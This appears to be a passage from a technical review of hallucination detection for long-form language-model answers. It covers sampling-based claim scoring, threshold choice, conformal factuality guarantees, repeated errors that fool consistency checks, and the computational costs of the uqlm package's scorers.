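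Adding a term for each group to the formula lowered the worst group's squared gap to 0.006, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.08. Scores for single claims improved only slightly. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the true-or-false label, fell from 0.152 to 0.143. The added terms can't help a reader find the errors in one biography, because they shift all the claims about a person by the same amount.

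### Choosing a threshold, and moving it

A ranking is enough for a reader who has time for exactly five checks, since the five lowest-scoring claims are the ones to check whatever their scores. A fixed threshold needs more. Suppose a check costs $c$, an uncorrected error does harm $h$, and a claim has probability $p$ of being correct. The claim is worth checking when $(1-p)h > c$, so the threshold should be

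$$\tau = 1 - \frac{c}{h}.$$

If leaving an error in is ten times as bad as having to check a claim, the reader should check every claim whose probability of being true is below 0.9. If it is only twice as bad, the threshold falls to 0.5. These thresholds are right only if the scores are calibrated.

CVS Health's *uqlm.scorers.longform.baseclass.uncertainty.LongFormUQ*, a reference page for the package behind the 2026 comparison, gives 1/3 as the default threshold for deleting claims and doesn't tie it to a particular scorer. For a typical graph, this threshold would delete almost every claim if the scores came from PageRank and almost none if they came from closeness centrality, which rarely falls much below 0.5.

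A user without labels might borrow a threshold from another field. Bouchard and colleagues tested this on Llama 4's answers using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with correct claims as the positive class. They split the claims from each question set in half, chose the threshold with the highest F1 on one half, and measured F1 on the other. They then repeated the measurement with the threshold from the other question set.

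These figures need a baseline. A program that accepts every claim has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of correct claims, $q$, so its F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2q}{1+q}.$$

For biographies, $q$ is 0.686 and the result is $1.372/1.686 \approx 0.814$. For science and geography, $q$ is 0.734 and the result is $1.468/1.734 \approx 0.847$.

| Questions | Scorer | Own threshold | Borrowed threshold | Accept every claim |
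|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Claim-response entailment | 0.840 | 0.812 | 0.814 |
| Biographies | Closeness centrality | 0.847 | 0.827 | 0.814 |
| Biographies | Questions, non-contradiction | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.814 |
| Science and geography | Claim-response entailment | 0.844 | 0.829 | 0.847 |
| Science and geography | Closeness centrality | 0.843 | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| Science and geography | Questions, non-contradiction | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.847 |

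Bouchard and colleagues concluded that a threshold can move to a new domain with minimal loss if the scorer stays the same. This is much less reassuring when the scorers are compared with a baseline that accepts everything. On science and geography, no scorer beat that baseline, even with a threshold tuned for the domain. On biographies, tuning raised the entailment scorer's F1 by 0.026, but using a threshold from another domain lost all of that gain. The closeness scorer kept less than half of its gain. The question-based scorer seemed to lose nothing, but its F1 was the same as the baseline's. Its thresholds were probably so low that it flagged almost nothing.

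F1 is a lenient target when most claims are correct. It equals twice the number of correct claims accepted, divided by the number of claims accepted plus the number of correct claims in the data. Accepting one more claim adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice the claim's probability of being correct to the numerator. This raises F1 when that probability is more than half the current F1. With an F1 of 0.84, that cutoff is 0.42, so the best threshold for F1 accepts some claims that are more likely false than true. Computing F1 for false claims instead would be more informative, because accepting every claim would then score 0.

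A threshold set for one scorer can work badly for another. The closeness threshold gave claim-response entailment an F1 of about 0.76 on both question sets, well below the baseline. For sentences, a threshold set for question-based cosine similarity gave sentence-response entailment an F1 of 0.40 on biographies and 0.39 on science and geography. Accepting every sentence would give about 0.58 and 0.70. The scores from different scorers fall in different parts of the scale, so anyone who changes the scorer needs to set the threshold again with labeled data.

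### Deleting claims and rewriting the answer

*Uncertainty-aware decoding* automatically deletes low-scoring claims and has a language model rewrite the answer from the remaining claims. In the version by Jiang and colleagues, the developer can set the threshold by judgment or at a percentile of the scores in a small training set.

Bouchard and colleagues tested percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. When they dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, accuracy rose from 0.72 to about 0.90. For every 100 claims, this means:

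| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 72 | 28 |
| Kept | 45 | 5 |
| Deleted | 27 | 23 |

The filter removed about four fifths of the false claims, but more than half of what it deleted was true. Deleting claims at random would have removed 14 false claims and 36 true ones, so the scores helped a good deal. Losing more than a third of the correct material matters little to someone who wants a few reliable facts for a caption, but it is a serious drawback for someone preparing a full biography.

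The true claims that the filter removes are unlikely to be random. With an entailment scorer, the filter tends to keep claims the model nearly always includes and drop less familiar facts. Counting the true claims that survive gives equal weight to losing a person's profession and losing an obscure early job, although a reader may have asked for the biography to learn the obscure detail.

Jiang and colleagues measured the trade-off between factuality and informativeness on biographies that GPT-3.5 wrote of 180 people. *Factuality* was the share of claims that were correct. *Informativeness* was the amount of content left, which they describe in one place as the number of true claims and in another as the number of claims. An answer with no claims scored 1 for factuality and 0 for informativeness. Uncertainty-aware decoding raised factuality by up to 18% over an ordinary answer with the same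 number of claims. It also did better than CoVe, in which a model checks and revises its own draft without using uncertainty scores.

Scoring claims by closeness centrality gave 2% to 4% higher factuality than the best alternative, and when 95% of the claims had to be correct, the answers contained 70% more true claims. The alternatives relied on yes-or-no support counts, which often tie and so leave few thresholds to choose from. The comparison did not include averaged entailment probabilities.

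The candidate claims can come from several sampled responses instead of one. Jiang and colleagues found that this gave a better trade-off when the answer should contain many claims, because there are more to choose from, but that using claims from only the original response reached a higher peak accuracy. Pooling also changes the task, since the rewritten answer may contain facts that were not in the original response.

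### What the rewritten answer hides

Suppose the filter removes the year of birth, the medal and its date from the biography of Teodora Malin, the invented cartographer. The result might read: "Teodora Malin was an Austrian cartographer from Graz. She trained in Vienna and mapped the Julian Alps." This looks like a complete short biography, with no sign that the filter deleted three doubtful claims. Bouchard and colleagues acknowledge that rewritten answers are more accurate but also seem more confident, which could lead readers to rely on them too much. In their example, about one in ten of the remaining claims is false.

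Response-level confidence can mislead if the program averages only the claims it kept. Suppose five claims score 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.62. Deleting the last two raises the mean to 0.90. Removing the lowest scores would raise the mean even if the scores were random, so only correctness labels can show whether the answer improved.

Deletion can also remove context that made the remaining claims useful. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) gives an example from a similar method. Asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people with that name and said it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only the blues musician Sleepy John Estes, so a user who wanted the football player gets no hint that the name is ambiguous.

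The rewriting model can introduce new errors. If the filter keeps the separate claims that Malin mapped the Alps and that she received a medal, the model may write that she received the medal for her maps, a connection that no scorer checked. The accuracy figures from the 2026 comparison seem to have been measured on the retained claims rather than the rewritten text, so they would not include such errors. A program can split and check the rewritten text again, but this takes more computation.

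Bouchard and colleagues respond to the concern about over-reliance with software that returns the original response, the score of every claim, whether the program kept it, the rewritten answer, and the confidence before and after the rewrite. This preserves the information but leaves the reader with 20 to 30 scores for a text of about 100 words.

### Helping readers handle many flags

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how readers deal with so many warnings. They first watched 12 people read long answers and mark anything that seemed uncertain. The participants wanted to see the most doubtful parts first, with details available on request, rather than every warning at once. Some wanted to set the confidence threshold themselves. They often ignored doubtful points that mattered little or would take long to settle.

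U-Lens marks doubtful passages, from single words to whole segments, and relations between statements that may not fit together. A side panel ranks them by priority, and a card for each one explains what might be wrong and suggests a way to check it. The scores for words, sentences and segments come from a classifier that uses signals recorded while the model wrote the answer, rather than from sampled responses, but presenting them poses the same problem.

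In the main experiment, 18 people each used U-Lens for one answer and a simpler display for another. The simpler display used the same classifier to label every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Participants could make only five checks before passing the text to a teammate.

| Result | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on passages with no error (out of five) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
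| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Mental demand (seven-point scale) | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Correct judgments about the checked passages | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The difference in correct judgments was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. U-Lens helped people choose what to check, but the study doesn't show that it made them better at deciding whether a passage was true. U-Lens also changed several things at once, so the study can't separate the effects of the smaller units, the ranking and the explanations. The participants were aged 18 to 26, and Mei and colleagues excluded answers with almost no errors or too many.

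Marking some passages also affects how people read the others. Six participants worried that following the system's suggestions would interrupt their reading and make the whole answer harder to understand. One said they read the unmarked text less carefully, and another would never have checked an unmarked sentence. A missed error may do more harm than it would without a detector, because readers can take the missing flag as approval. A low threshold keeps the number of flags manageable but misses more errors. Ranking the claims and letting readers inspect all of them partly avoids this problem, though readers may still stop after the first few.

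### Thresholds with a guarantee

None of these thresholds comes with a promise about the finished answer. *Conformal factuality*, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced, provides one. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate $\alpha$ and collects $n$ labeled answers:

1. A program splits each answer into claims and scores them, and people label each claim as correct or not.
2. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold above which every claim is correct. This is the score of the answer's highest-scoring false claim.
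3. It sorts these $n$ values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For new answers, it keeps only the claims that score above this value.

Suppose the highest-scoring false claims in nine labeled biographies have scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. For a target of 80%, the position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.70. The highest false score in a new biography is equally likely to fall in any of the ten gaps below, between and above these nine values. Eight of those gaps lie at or below 0.70, and in those cases the filter removes every false claim.

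In general, the probability that a filtered answer contains no false claim is at least $1-\alpha$ and, for this way of filtering, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores. It would hold even with random scores, but the program would have to delete far more claims. Stricter targets need more labeled answers. A target of 95% needs at least 19, because with only nine, for example, the threshold would have to be the tenth value, which doesn't exist.

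This target is much stricter than 90% accuracy on individual claims. At that accuracy, an answer with ten claims would have only a 35% chance of containing no errors if the errors were independent.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 hand-labeled answers from each of three datasets. Their best practical score counted how many of five sampled responses contained the claim and used GPT-4's stated confidence to break ties. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers with no false claim from roughly 25% to 80%. For questions people had typed into a search engine, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, a similar gain required removing only a tenth.

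The guarantee holds on average across possible sets of labeled answers and new questions. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, the average result closely matched the target, but results from single splits had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A developer who labels only 25 answers and aims for 80% could therefore end up with 71% or 89%.

The labeled and new answers must also be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that they come from the same source in no particular order. A new model, a changed prompt or a shift from famous people to obscure ones can break this condition. The guarantee covers only what the labels measure, such as support in Wikipedia. It also assumes that the rewriting step neither adds nor removes claims. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the retained claims beside the rewritten answer so that users can check this.

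### Missed subgroups and empty answers

A target that holds on average can fail for particular kinds of question. In Liu and Wu's biographies, ordinary conformal methods came very close to their targets overall, but the average error across the 77 groups reached 0.1 in some tests. With a target of 80%, that could mean 70% for one group and 90% for another. Methods that set a separate threshold for poorly served groups, or include group membership when predicting the threshold, reduced these errors for both models and all the scores tested. The improvement was smaller than for calibration. Developers have to name the groups in advance and collect enough labels for each, so these methods don't protect any group they leave out.

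An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, show how much this can matter. Their system searches for documents in up to three steps, using the results of each step to choose the next search. It then scores each claim by how closely a retrieved document matches both the question and the claim. The conformal step is the same, although the scores do not come from sampled responses. They tested two models on three question sets, with 60 questions for each combination.

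With a target of 95%, between 95.8% and 97.2% of the filtered answers had no unsupported claim, compared with 56% to 76% before filtering. But only 4% to 31% of the claims were kept, and only 10% to 51% of the answers had any content left. This was partly because each test used only 30 labeled answers. The formula therefore selected position $\lceil 31 \times 0.95 \rceil = 30$, the highest value, so one confidently wrong answer could set the threshold for every answer.

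The answers that still had content were not always reliable. For GPT-4o mini on questions from Google searches, raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of answers that kept any claims from 65% to just under 10%. The share of those answers that were fully supported stayed between 70% and 74%, and was only 72% at the stricter target. On trivia questions, the same change raised full support among non-empty answers from 81% to 95%. Rehman and Yeh's score measures how relevant a claim is to the retrieved documents, and a false claim can be highly relevant. Where false claims score as high as true ones, a stricter threshold produces more empty answers without making the remaining ones more accurate.

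## When does agreement between samples mislead?

Every sampling-based score relies on true statements recurring across samples and false ones varying. The score misleads when the model repeats a false statement in every sample, or when the model changes or omits a true one.

Suppose Teodora Malin, the invented cartographer, was really born in Linz in 1911, but most of the model's training text about her copies an old mistake and says Graz. All five sampled biographies say Graz. Two of them give 1911 as her year of birth, and the other three each give a different year. If the entailment probability is 0.90 for a sample that states a claim and 0.02 for one that contradicts it, the scores are

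$$c(\text{Graz}) = 0.90, \qquad c(1911) = \frac{2 \times 0.90 + 3 \times 0.02}{5} \approx 0.37.$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the true year and passes the false birthplace. Any threshold that flags the birthplace also flags the year, because the year has the lower score. A true detail that the samples omit also scores low, as it did in the earlier comparison of consistency functions.

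### How repeated errors limit a detector

A model can learn a false statement directly, because training text inevitably contains errors and half-truths (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). It can also fall back on a common answer. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) suggests that a model asked for an obscure person's occupation sometimes settles on a frequent answer such as "politician" and repeats it confidently.

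A simple calculation shows how much these errors matter. Suppose a share $r$ of the false claims recur as consistently as typical true claims, and the detector ranks all the other false claims perfectly. Its AUROC is then

$$(1-r) + 0.5r = 1 - \frac{r}{2}.$$

If a fifth of the false claims are of this kind, the AUROC can't exceed 0.90. If half are, it can't exceed 0.75.

The share of errors that repeat across samples may grow as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that errors which vary between samples become much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors stay about as frequent or become more so. Suppose a small model makes 20 varying errors and 5 repeated ones per 100 claims, and a larger model makes 5 of each. The larger model is more accurate, but the highest possible AUROC for a detector that relies on agreement falls from 0.90 to 0.75. All four types of detector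 the paper tested had serious trouble with repeated errors.

### Combining consistency with token probability

Chauhan's taxonomy sorts errors by how well the sampled answers agree and by the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. It is named after the four combinations of these two measurements.

| | Samples disagree | Samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | *Drift*: a different confident error each time. Sampling or a judge can catch it. | *Entrenched*: the same confident error each time. Only an independent judge can catch it. |
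| **Low token probability** | *Confabulation*: a different hesitant error each time. All three methods can catch it. | *Knotted*: the same hesitant error each time. Token probabilities or a judge can catch it. |

A *judge* is a language model that grades the answer, and an independent judge has different training from the model that wrote it. Malin's false birthplace, "Graz", would be entrenched if the writing model gave it a high probability and knotted if the probability was low.

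Chauhan tested the scheme on short answers by Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from earlier model generations. The test used four sets of about 500 questions each, with five samples per question. The table shows the best AUROC of each kind of scorer on two of the sets, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and PopQA (questions about people, places and other entities).

| Questions | Model | Sampling | Token probabilities | Judge |
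|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| PopQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| PopQA | GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| PopQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

On TriviaQA, sampling worked much less well for the two stronger models, as would be expected if a larger share of their errors recurred across samples. On PopQA it worked better for them, so sampling does not always work less well for stronger models.

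The two methods caught different errors. Going by the published shares, when GPT-4o judged Llama-3-8B's wrong answers on PopQA, it flagged about 21% of them that the sampling scorer missed, and the sampling scorer flagged about 8% that the judge missed. For GPT-4o's own wrong answers, the best judge was the much smaller Llama-3-8B, and the sampling scorer flagged at least 36% that this judge missed. Most of the disagreements in this second case were confabulations, which the sampling scorer flags by definition, so the judge missed those errors. Chauhan nevertheless presents the result as evidence for adding a judge.

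Another test used 500 questions that have no known answer. Scorers of all three kinds did little better than chance, and many did worse. Chauhan attributes this to confident inventions that the models repeat, and classifies 62% to 72% of the answers as entrenched. But that classification is unreliable for GPT-4o and Gemini because it measured agreement by exact word matching, which gave every answer a score of zero. The thresholding procedure then treated all of them as cases where the samples agree.

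The entailment scorer provides better evidence. Its AUROC was only 0.36 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Gemini, so answers graded as inventions tended to agree with their samples more than answers graded as admitting uncertainty did. However, only 47 GPT-4o answers and 60 Gemini answers were graded as admitting uncertainty. The grader also relied on set phrases such as "I don't know", so it would have counted an answer that rejected the question without using one as an invention.

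Chauhan proposes extending the taxonomy to long answers by measuring both properties for each claim, but has not tested this. Extracted claims are reworded, so a program would first have to find the words in the original answer that express each one, and the same claim may be worded differently in each sample. The short-answer results are also weak evidence about omissions, because a reply to a single question can rarely leave out the requested fact.

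### When one false claim leads to another

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tested a sampling detector on claims from long answers. Four Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote answers on a wide range of topics, and Claude labeled the claims using web searches. Unsupported claims often came in runs. In the 8-billion-parameter model's answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, 50% of the claims that followed an unsupported one were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one.

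For each unsupported claim, an entailment model sorted 25 other answers to the same prompt into those that supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The detector's score was the entropy of the split across these three groups, with higher values meaning a stronger warning. Across the language models tested, the score averaged 0.26 to 0.37 for the first claim in a run of unsupported claims and 0.17 to 0.26 for the later ones, a drop of 28% to 34% for each model. There were almost four times as many later claims as first claims.

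Chakrabarti explains the drop by comparing the model with a stronger one. If $p_M$ and $p_O$ are the probabilities that the model and the stronger model give to the next token, and $\delta = \log p_M - \log p_O$ is their disagreement, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^2] = \mathrm{KL}(p_M \,\|\, p_O)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta].$$

The first term is the square of the average disagreement, and the second measures how much the disagreement varies between possible tokens. The model's entropy appears only in the first term. After the first false claim in an answer, the entropy fell halfway back within about one token, while the disagreement took three to five. Chakrabarti concludes that a detector limited to the model's own outputs can't measure the second term and needs outside information.

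The formula shows that such a detector can't calculate the disagreement, but it can't calculate the first term either. The detector can still be useful in practice if agreement between samples correlates with truth, and the AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.8 on biography claims show that it often does.

The experiment also doesn't give a detection rate, because it scored only unsupported claims. Follow-on errors could still stand out if true claims have even lower entropy. This form of entropy also treats silence as agreement. Suppose 5 of the 25 answers support the first invented claim and 20 don't mention it, while none of the 25 mentions the next one. The entropy falls from 0.50 to 0, so the warning disappears. If the entailment probability is 0.90 for an answer that supports the claim and 0.05 for one that doesn't mention it, the average probability falls from 0.22 to 0.05, which makes the warning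 stronger.

This pattern seems likely, since an answer without the first invention would probably not contain one that builds on it. The result is therefore a reason for caution about entropy over these three groups. Researchers would need to score both the true and the false claims in these answers with claim-response entailment to find out whether it has the same weakness.

### Do reasoning models hide their disagreements?

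A model that reasons before answering might give the same version of the facts each time, leaving less variation to measure. In the 2026 comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had the least varied claims on both question sets, but detection wasn't clearly worse. However, the researchers didn't vary how much the models reasoned, and Amit and colleagues, who found lower AUROCs for reasoning models on SALT, didn't test sampling detectors. Running one model with several reasoning budgets and scoring its claims by sampling would test this more directly.

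Agreement can also mislead when the reasoning is visible, because samples may reach the same conclusion in different ways. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether detectors respond to the reasoning or only to the final answer. Five models wrote ten step-by-step solutions to each problem in four sets, covering mathematics, science, cause and effect, and keeping track of objects. The researchers then replaced every final answer with the correct one in one test, and deleted the lines that announced the answer in another. Neither change affected the reasoning, so a detector that judges reasoning should still work in both tests.

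Many detectors gave very different results in the two tests. RACE, which combines the consistency of the reasoning with that of the answers, had an AUROC of 0.24 on Gemma 3's science solutions when all the final answers were correct and 0.59 when the answer lines were missing. On the object-tracking problems, its AUROC was 0.76 in the first test and 0.55 in the second. The AUROC of a detector that judged only the reasoning would not change this much.

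Scorers that compare final answers inevitably fell to an AUROC of exactly 0.50 when all the answers were made identical, so that result is less informative. Some other detectors were stable, including non-contradiction between complete solutions. On mathematics, its AUROC was 0.64 to 0.71 with corrected answers and 0.65 to 0.73 without answer lines, so it was picking up something in the working. On science questions it was also stable, but mostly near or below chance.

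Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a detector, TRACT, from simple features of the text such as hedging words, the length of steps and the overlap in vocabulary between solutions. It had the highest AUROC in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and problem set when the final answers were corrected. Its stability is partly built in, because it removes answer lines before computing anything. The labels record only whether the original final answer was right, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning counts as correct, and none of these results shows that a detector can find a faulty step.

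The same problem can arise in a long report that ends with a recommendation. Ten samples may all make the same recommendation but support it with different arguments, some of them false. The whole answer could then get a high score, while scoring each claim separately would at least show which supporting statements lack agreement. But valid arguments can also differ, so true statements would sometimes score low.

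### What other evidence can add

More samples from the same model can't correct either failure, so a detector needs a different kind of evidence. The table lists five options for the same claims.

| Evidence | Could catch a repeated error if … | Could clear a true detail that samples vary or omit if … | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | the model expresses doubt when asked about the claim | the model is confident when asked about it | Prompts and replies |
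| Token probabilities | the repeated words have low probability | the original words have high probability | Token probabilities |
| Probe of activations | the activations differ for true and false claims | the activations differ for true and false claims | Activations and labeled examples |
| Samples from another model | the other model doesn't make the same error | the other model's answers include the detail | Prompts and replies for both models |
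| Retrieved documents | a document contradicts the claim | a document supports the claim | A searchable, reliable collection |

Stated confidence is the easiest to add, but on biography claims its AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.69, well below that of claim-response entailment. In Chauhan's experiments, models also judged their own short answers poorly. On TriviaQA, self-grading had an AUROC of 0.67 for Llama-3-8B, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.54 for Gemini, in each case well below sampling. Poor self-grading is to be expected for learned errors, because a model that always writes "Graz" will probably also judge it correct.

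Token probabilities can do as well as sampling and require only one answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of predicting whether Qwen3-4B could solve a mathematics problem in at least one of five attempts. The lowest token probability in a single answer gave a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two outcomes) of 0.76. Self-consistency and semantic entropy, each using five answers, gave 0.78 and 0.75. But the accuracy of token probabilities depends heavily on the model, and they were almost useless for rating the Gemini models' biographies in the 2026 comparison.

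A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict correctness from a model's internal activations. Chauhan trained one on the last layer of Llama-3-8B using TriviaQA. It had an AUROC of 0.72 on other TriviaQA questions but only 0.44 on the unanswerable questions. A probe of an earlier layer reached 0.63 on the unanswerable questions, but its confidence interval only just excluded chance (0.5) after correction for testing four layers. A probe can fail on a kind of question it wasn't trained on, even if the activations contain some useful information.

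*Too Consistent to Detect* reports that repeated errors often differ from one model to another. Its method therefore adds activations from a second model to the probe, which significantly improved detection of these errors in three model families. Users without access to activations can draw samples from a second model instead. If five biographies by another model all give Linz as Malin's birthplace, adding them to the original five lowers the score for Graz from 0.90 to 0.46. However, if the second model rarely gets facts about Malin right, its samples will also lower the scores of true claims.

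A second model can also serve as a judge, but it won't necessarily detect errors better just because it was trained differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was no better than sampling at detecting GPT-4o's errors on TriviaQA. Combining methods helped on PopQA, where the best single judge of GPT-4o's answers had an AUROC of 0.79 on held-out questions, and averaging the three best scorers raised this to 0.86.

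Retrieved documents can address both failures, because a document can contradict a statement that every sample repeats or support one that most samples omit. In Manakul and colleagues' test, a single Wikipedia paragraph was better than 20 samples for identifying true sentences, but not for identifying false ones. Retrieval fails when the documents contain the same error as the answer or don't cover the subject. It is also hard to evaluate fairly, because a detector and a grader that rely on the same Wikipedia article will agree even when the article is wrong.

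A program that looks up only the claims flagged by sampling can clear the true birth year, but it will never check the false birthplace, which scored 0.90. To catch errors that the samples repeat, it also has to look up some claims on which all the samples agree.

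## What do the designs cost, and which choices fit together?

Sampling multiplies the computation needed for each answer. A detector makes extra calls to a large language model to draw samples, extract claims or answer questions, and compares pairs of texts, usually with a small entailment model. Bouchard and colleagues give formulas for both the calls and the comparisons. In the versions below, $m$ is the number of samples and $N$ is the number of units in the original response.

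- Unit-response scoring compares each unit with each sample, which takes $mN$ comparisons. It needs $m$ calls for the samples, plus one to extract the claims if the units are claims.
- Matched-unit scoring compares each unit with every unit of every sample. If the samples have about as many units as the original, this takes $mN^2$ comparisons. Sentences need only the $m$ calls for the samples. Claims would need $2m+1$, because a model has to extract them from every response.
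- Graph-based scoring compares each of the $U$ claims on the merged list with each sample, which takes $mU$ comparisons. It needs $3m+1$ calls: $m$ to draw the samples, $m+1$ to extract claims and $m$ to merge them.
- Unit-question scoring needs no sampled responses. With $Q$ questions per unit and $r$ further answers to compare with the first answer to each question, it takes $rQN$ comparisons and $N(1+Q(r+1))$ calls, plus one call if the units are claims.

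Rewriting the answer after deletion adds one call. The table applies the formulas to an answer with 5 sentences, 25 claims and 75 merged claims. The calculations use ten samples unless stated otherwise, one question per claim or two per sentence, and five further answers per question.

| Scorer | Comparisons | Extra calls | Comparison time per question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-response | 50 | 10 | 0.5 hours |
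| Matched-sentence | 250 | 10 | 2.5 hours |
| Sentence questions | 50 | 65 | 0.5 hours |
| Claim-response | 250 | 11 | 2.5 hours |
| Claim-response, five samples | 125 | 6 | 1.25 hours (calculated) |
| Graph-based | about 750 | 31 | 7.5 hours |
| Claim questions | 125 | 176 | 2.5 hours (listed for 250 comparisons) |
| Matched-claim | about 6,250 | 21 | 62.5 hours (calculated) |

The times cover one model's answers to one question set of 400 or 500 prompts. Bouchard and colleagues ran DeBERTa-large on a single NVIDIA T4, a modest data-center graphics processor from 2018. They left out the time for model calls because it depends on the provider's hardware and rate limits. The times are best read as rough estimates because they are exactly proportional to the number of comparisons, although comparing two short answers should take less time than comparing a claim with a whole biography.

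The published runtime table lists about 250 comparisons for claim questions, but the study's stated settings give $5 \times 1 \times 25 = 125$. Two questions per claim, or ten further answers, would give 250. If 125 comparisons is right, the runtime should be about 1.25 hours.

Claim-response scoring with five samples costs about half as much as with ten and usually loses less than 0.01 in AUROC.

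### When comparisons become expensive

When the entailment model is small, calls to the language model usually add more overhead than the comparisons. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026), a study of uncertainty scores for question answering and summaries, attributes most of the overhead to drawing extra samples and describes the entailment model as lightweight.

The balance changes if a large language model makes the comparisons, because each comparison then becomes a call. Claim-response scoring with five samples would need 131 calls instead of 6. *IUQ*, where the model under test does all the work, reports the average number of tokens used at each stage:

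| Stage | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Writing the original response | 262 |
| Drawing samples | 1,331 |
| Extracting claims | 2,906 |
| Checking claims against samples | 135,597 |
| Writing questions | 10,356 |
| Answering questions | 29,902 |
| Checking answers for contradictions | 73,609 |

Checking claims against samples takes about 97% of the tokens in the first four stages. *IUQ* reports that its questions add 47% more tokens, but the baseline for that figure includes 99,586 tokens for grading claims against a reference text, which a deployed detector doesn't do. Without the grading, the questions add about 81%.

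The number of calls also doesn't predict waiting time well. A program can draw all the samples in parallel, and some providers return several from a single call. Merging claims for a graph is slower because each merge needs the list produced by the previous one.

### How a choice at one stage limits the others

Finer splitting increases computation much faster for some scorers than for others. Five times as many units require five times as many comparisons for unit-response scoring but 25 times as many for matched-unit scoring. At the T4's speed, matching claims for all ten combinations of model and question set would have taken about 26 days, and Bouchard and colleagues left out this method because it required too much computation.

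Small claims work well for comparison with whole responses, because a sample can support one fact without repeating the rest of the sentence. But they are hard to turn into good questions, because a single fact often has no question with exactly one right answer. Asking about 25 claims also takes 176 calls, compared with 65 for five sentences. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that medium-sized units, such as factoids, might work better for questions, but they didn't test any.

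Deletion requires splitting the answer into claims rather than sentences. Between 42% and 65% of the sentences in the data failed the grader's check, so deleting every faulty sentence would remove about half of a typical answer, including many true details. Graph-based scoring also requires claims. Its merged list contains facts that were not in the original answer, so what remains after deletion can include new facts.

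A scorer that ranks claims well may still give poor averages. Betweenness centrality had an AUROC of 0.72 on claims from Llama 4's biographies, but its averages correlated with the biographies' accuracy at −0.34, so less accurate biographies tended to get higher scores. Its values depend on the size and shape of each graph, which may be why they don't compare well between answers. An entailment model returns all three probabilities at once, so a developer can use a different score for each task, ranking units by entailment and averaging their non-contradiction probabilities, without extra comparisons.

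Changing the scorer requires a new threshold, and changing the number of samples sometimes does too. CVS Health's *Graph-Based Uncertainty Quantification (Long-Text)*, a software demonstration, scores claims about Queen Suthida of Thailand by their average support across what appear to be six responses, the original and five samples. It deletes claims that score below 1/3. A claim supported by two of the six responses should score almost exactly 1/3, but entailment probabilities rarely reach 1, so the program scored such claims at about 0.331 and deleted them, including one that gave the date of the royal wedding. With ten samples, the possible levels of support would fall at different points relative to the threshold.

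### The uqlm package

*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) describes uqlm, an open-source Python package that includes all the scorers in the comparative study. The study's four authors are among the package's six. All of them worked for CVS Health, which maintains the package, and received its stock while doing the research. They therefore have an interest in the package's success, but less obviously in the success of any one scorer, since the package includes all the scorers compared.

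*Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, the summary page for the UQLM package, also lists token-probability scorers, language-model judges, weighted combinations of scorers, and tools for checking generated code. It rates the added delay of the long-text scorers as high to very high. The table gives these scorers' defaults, taken from CVS Health's reference pages, including *uqlm.scorers.qa.LongTextQA* and *uqlm.scorers.graph.LongTextGraph*.

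| Setting | Comparison with samples | Questions | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Claim | Claim | Claim |
| Evidence | Five sampled responses | One question per unit, five answers | Five sampled responses |
| Score | Entailment probability | Entailment probability | Closeness centrality |
| Aggregation | Mean | Mean | Mean |
| Deletion | Off (threshold 1/3 if on) | Off (threshold 1/3 if on) | Off (threshold 1/3 if on) |

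The defaults for comparison with samples match the study's advice, but changing only one of them can cause problems. A user who switches from whole-response comparison to matching but keeps claims as the unit gets the design that needs the most computation in the cost table, with about 3,125 comparisons per answer even with five samples. The question scorer defaults to entailment, which the study didn't test for questions.

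### A cheap screen for many routine answers

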